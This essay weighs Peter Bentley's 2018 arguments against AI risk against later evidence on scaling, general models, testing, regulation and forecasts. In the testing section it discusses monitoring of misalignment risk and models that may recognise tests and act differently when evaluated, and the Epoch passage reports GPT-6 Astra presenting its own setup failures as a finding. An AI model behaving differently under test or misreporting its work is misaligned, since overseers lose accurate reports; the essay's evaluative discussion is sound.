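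In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. Häggström noted in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* that GPT-3 used no new methods and that the improvement came solely from "brute-force upscaling". He wrote that nobody knew how far this approach could go, so it was legitimate to ask whether making such models bigger might be the crucial step. Size had turned out to matter far more than Bentley allowed in 2018. Häggström had earlier defended people against the charge of believing in the power of size, and GPT-3 gave them better reason to believe in it.

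### Bentley's six tasks

One claim in the essay is specific enough to check. No AI on the planet, Bentley wrote, not even one that used fashionable deep learning, could use the same method to do all of the following:

- process speech
- drive a car
- learn a complex video game
- control a robot as it runs along a busy city street
- wash dishes in a sink
- plan an investment strategy for a company

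Bentley's "method" could mean a way of building systems, such as deep learning, which trains a many-layered neural network on large amounts of data, or it could mean one finished system that does everything. His wording fits the first meaning, but his picture of isolated programs depends on something closer to the second.

AI has come closest to a single system for tasks that don't require a body. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, handled speech, text and images in one network. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, is an agent based on the company's general model, Gemini, and plays a range of three-dimensional video games, including some that it did not train on. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares general models on 206 professional tasks in 11 domains, including finance, quantitative trading, chip design, biology and law.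 Testing one model on all of these would have made little sense in 2018. The tasks do not, however, record any company's actual investments.

Driverless cars have also arrived, and by 2025 Waymo was running them as taxis in several American cities. Its researchers had also built an experimental system, EMMA, by retraining Gemini, a general model, to turn camera images into a path for the car. Bentley thought something close to this could not be done.

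Robots can almost do the dishes. In 2025 the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, using the same network design it had used for folding towels and handling parcels. The company said the new job had required new data but no new algorithm. But loading a dishwasher is easier than scrubbing a pan, and a company's demonstration is weaker evidence than a taxi service.

The evidence is thinnest for running. Humanoid robots ran a half marathon in Beijing in April 2025, and the winner finished in about two hours and forty minutes. But the robots ran in a separate lane from the human runners, and people accompanied them, so the race tested their legs and batteries more than their ability to cope with a crowd.

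If "method" means a way of building systems, deep learning now handles most of the list and is behind the progress on every item. If it means one trained system, Bentley's claim is stronger, because none of the systems named here does all six, and the cars and humanoids run networks trained for their own jobs. Even so, engineers who reuse a general model for driving are mostly supplying new data rather than inventing a new structure for each problem.

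### What scale has bought

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes modern AI in a way that almost reverses Bentley's second law. He writes that the field's seemingly diverse techniques for particular abilities mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, so such a program relies on exactly the structure that the No Free Lunch theorem assumes away.

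The measure of success is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities across every word or word fragment in a text. A lower number means better prediction.

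According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the models typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Small differences in these probabilities seem to correspond to large differences in ability.

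*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing, would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further gain takes more computing than the last. Bentley was right about diminishing returns in that sense, but developers have kept ahead of them by spending far more on computing and using it better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, though with great uncertainty. An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that more computing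 had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

OpenAI's record also gives Bentley some support. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models still improved greatly, mostly through what developers did after pretraining. The main addition was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets rewards for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability.

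So when one technique stalled, people did have to find another, much as Bentley had said at the workshop. But he was wrong about how much each new technique would cover. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants, which is a wide range for one method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

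The sharp bend in 2026 is harder to interpret. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. If so, the pace may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability do not show the same bend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. These doubts are a reason not to extend the steep line very far, though they do not bring back the idea that each problem needs its own algorithm.

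### Where general models still fall short

General models are better at some tasks than others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematical ability, but scored 164 for software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These two general models differ in emphasis, but much less than a number-plate reader differs from a chess program.

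The gaps are larger in real work. The research group Epoch AI gives models jobs that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the job was clearly defined, than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but still designed a chart too cluttered to communicate well.

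A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong and colleagues had already given one reason for such a gap, which is that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

Bentley could reasonably say that this shows the structure is unfinished, and that somebody will have to invent the missing piece. He may be right, but poor judgement spoils both graphics and experiments, so a remedy might improve many kinds of work. The limits of what AI can do also change. Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from its October trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step.

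## Does the need for testing limit AI, and what did Bentley want regulated?

Bentley's third law is that intelligence needs exhaustive testing. He aims it at people who expect ever-faster computers to make AI surpass humans, though few serious writers think speed alone would do that. In his chapter of the report he wrote with colleagues, he argues that an intelligent system is so intricate that any small change meant to improve it may destroy some or all of its existing abilities. Engineers cannot predict mathematically which abilities will survive, so they must retest everything after each change, and the number of test cases multiplies as the system becomes more capable.

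Bentley's example is a program that sorts objects into two classes. If it goes by colour alone and knows ten colours, it can tell at most ten kinds of object apart. With ten shades of each colour, there are 100 kinds. With a hundred features that each take ten values, there are 10¹⁰⁰. He then asks the reader to imagine that the program is driving a car and the two classes are "road" and "obstacle".

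Faster computers hardly help with numbers like these. If their speed doubles every eighteen months, they take about five years to become ten times as fast, and a single extra feature with ten values cancels that gain. Bentley concludes that testing time may grow exponentially with intelligence, and that this may put a practical limit on intelligence. He compares the difficulty to that of approaching the speed of light.

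### Nobody tests everything

Häggström replies that every engineering project makes do with partial testing. He asks Bentley to work out how many cases the makers of Microsoft Word would have had to check to test it completely, and how many pages it would take to write that number down. Suppose a page holds 3,000 characters, chosen from about 100 letters, digits and symbols. Then there are 100³⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, possible pages. That number has 6,001 digits and would fill two pages. The number of possible 300-page documents would fill 600. Word has bugs, but people still use it to write documents of that length.

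In the English passage that Häggström quotes, Bentley asks for tests on "all likely permutations" of the problem, but the Parliament's Spanish translation has "possible" instead of "likely". The difference matters because the figure of 10¹⁰⁰ counts possible cases, and a car will meet almost none of them.

Testers can also take a sample, as pollsters do. Suppose a program fails in one case in 1,000. The chance that it gets through 3,000 independent trials without failing is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A less reliable program would have an even smaller chance. So about 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible cases, so the number of trials needed is the same for 100 kinds of object as for 10¹⁰⁰.

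Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million clean trials, and the death rate per mile driven is roughly in that range. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that they kill no more often per mile than American drivers do. Bentley mentions that Google's test cars had driven 2,777,585 km (about 1.7 million miles) by June 2016, which is less than 1% of that distance. A major change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Bentley is right that testing is slow, but it is slow because the failures that matter are rare and do serious harm, and the number of possible cases has little to do with it.

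Neither calculation covers conditions unlike those in the tests. On 18 March 2018, eight days before the European Parliament published *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle. The person at the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone.

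### Ability and trust

Under the third law, testing limits both what AI can do and how far people can trust it. Only the claim about trust holds up well.

Bentley's model of thorough testing is evolution, which he says has tried countless trillions of brains in every possible situation. But evolution tested brains only in the situations that came up. Those didn't include electric lamps, which moths circle, or cars, which people can still drive, with some accidents. This partial testing produced the most capable brains we know of, though they are unreliable in some situations.

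The same goes for recent AI. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release in June 2026. The tests could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to find one. Based on all the evidence it had, METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The shortage of good tests made people less sure of what the model could do, but it did not make the model less capable.

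Bentley also quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who found it hard to see why anyone would install such systems widely without a lot of testing. In practice, widespread use has become part of the testing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed in March that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

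In August, Anthropic published a longer assessment of its models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous material, which it had not noticed at the time. Its best task-based tests of whether AI could automate AI research had saturated, so they could no longer show much about how capable the models were.

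Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the misalignment argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

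This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but later ones call for caution because limited ability is the one protection that AI companies are working hard to remove. In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It added that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

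The sampling calculation also assumes that a program behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is a safe assumption for a number-plate reader. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, may have stronger hidden abilities, and may change suddenly as they get larger. If a model can tell a test from a real job, 3,000 clean trials show only how it behaves in tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

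A lack of trust can slow AI down, as Bentley expected, if people choose to act on it. Unlike the speed of light, the need for testing is a limit that a company can ignore, by releasing a model it has not tested enough. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents in 2026. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, on its own if necessary, whenever it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

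### Certificates, crossings and news feeds

Bentley believes that alarm about extinction could itself cost lives, by distracting people from the AI that already runs safety-critical machines. He wants specific rules and certification for each such use. A system that keeps learning, or that gets an update, would have to pass its tests again, as a human pilot does. He also asks for:

- road-safety tests and certification for driverless cars
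- new driving exams for the people who own them
- standard signals that tell pedestrians the car has seen them
- rules to stop AI-driven news feeds from polarising the public

The crash in Tempe is a good argument for the first two. Bentley had warned in a footnote about drivers with no training in staying alert enough to take back control.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adopts much of Bentley's approach to certification. Companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must check them against set requirements before putting them on the market, and again after a substantial change. The Act is more lenient than Bentley about systems that keep learning, because changes the maker planned for in the original assessment do not require a new one. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission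 proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act also covers the possible future dangers that Bentley wanted lawmakers to leave to films. Makers of the most powerful general models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission's 2025 code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. So the EU has legislated for both present and possible future dangers, whereas Bentley had treated them as alternatives.

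In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Lawmakers have less time than survey respondents, so Bentley may still be right that catastrophic risks distract them from present harms.

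Cars mostly come under separate laws. In 2022 the EU adopted a procedure for approving fully automated vehicles, at first in small numbers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot schemes for driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

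The British Act creates no new driving exam. It deals with the inattentive driver by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is in control, provided that they take over after a proper request. Signals to pedestrians have progressed less. Mercedes-Benz has permission in California and Nevada to use turquoise lamps that show when its automated system is on, but the lamps don't indicate whether the car has detected a pedestrian.

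The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires the largest platforms to explain how they rank content in news feeds, offer a version that does not rely on a profile of the user, and assess their effects on public debate. It does not ban feeds that polarise people, and a law that did would be hard to write without also restricting ordinary political argument.

### A history of bad forecasts

Bentley's last argument, drawn from history, is that grand claims about AI do real damage. He takes Claude Shannon's prediction of 1961 to mean that machines would walk, talk and think for themselves by the mid-1970s, and says that forty years after that date people could barely make a robot walk. He argues that such claims bring publicity, then investment and new regulation. When the technology disappoints, the investment dries up, the rules stifle innovation, and AI gets a bad reputation.

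AI funding has collapsed before. In Britain, a harsh report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led to deep cuts, and American military funders lost patience at about the same time. In the late 1980s, the market for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, also collapsed. Regulation had little to do with either episode, since there were hardly any rules on AI at the time.

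No such collapse has followed the boom Bentley was writing about. Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes $500 billion in deals for computing power by Anthropic alone. Investors may yet lose much of that money, but the earlier crashes only delayed AI. Neural networks were out of favour for much of the 1970s, and almost every system in this debate now uses them. Shannon, too, was wrong mainly about the date, since machines that walk and talk now exist, about half a century later than he predicted.

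Bentley then applies this history to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that found a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. He says this sounds familiar and will prove just as inaccurate. Häggström accuses him of quoting the survey in "shamelessly misleading fashion" but doesn't say how. Bentley gives the figure correctly and mentions that opinions varied widely, but he is wrong to treat it as another boast like Shannon's. Shannon confidently gave a date, whereas an even chance over 45 years leaves the timing uncertain.

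Grace and colleagues put many of the same questions to a much larger group in 2023 and published the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024):

| | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 352 | 2,778 |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines could take over every occupation | 2138 | 2116 |
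| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Bentley could object that these forecasts are unreliable. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the researchers put the two events about 70 years apart, apparently because of how the questions were worded. The forecast date for every task also became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that the researchers had no firm knowledge of the future.

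But these forecasts have been too pessimistic, not too optimistic as Bentley expected. The researchers in the 2016 survey thought that AI would be able to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but pupils were handing in ChatGPT's essays within weeks of its release in November 2022. Experts have also been too pessimistic about other technologies. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

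Häggström pointed out that Bentley's distrust of forecasts should extend to his own. The forecast of an even chance by 2061 may be badly wrong, but Bentley has no better grounds for putting the chance at zero.
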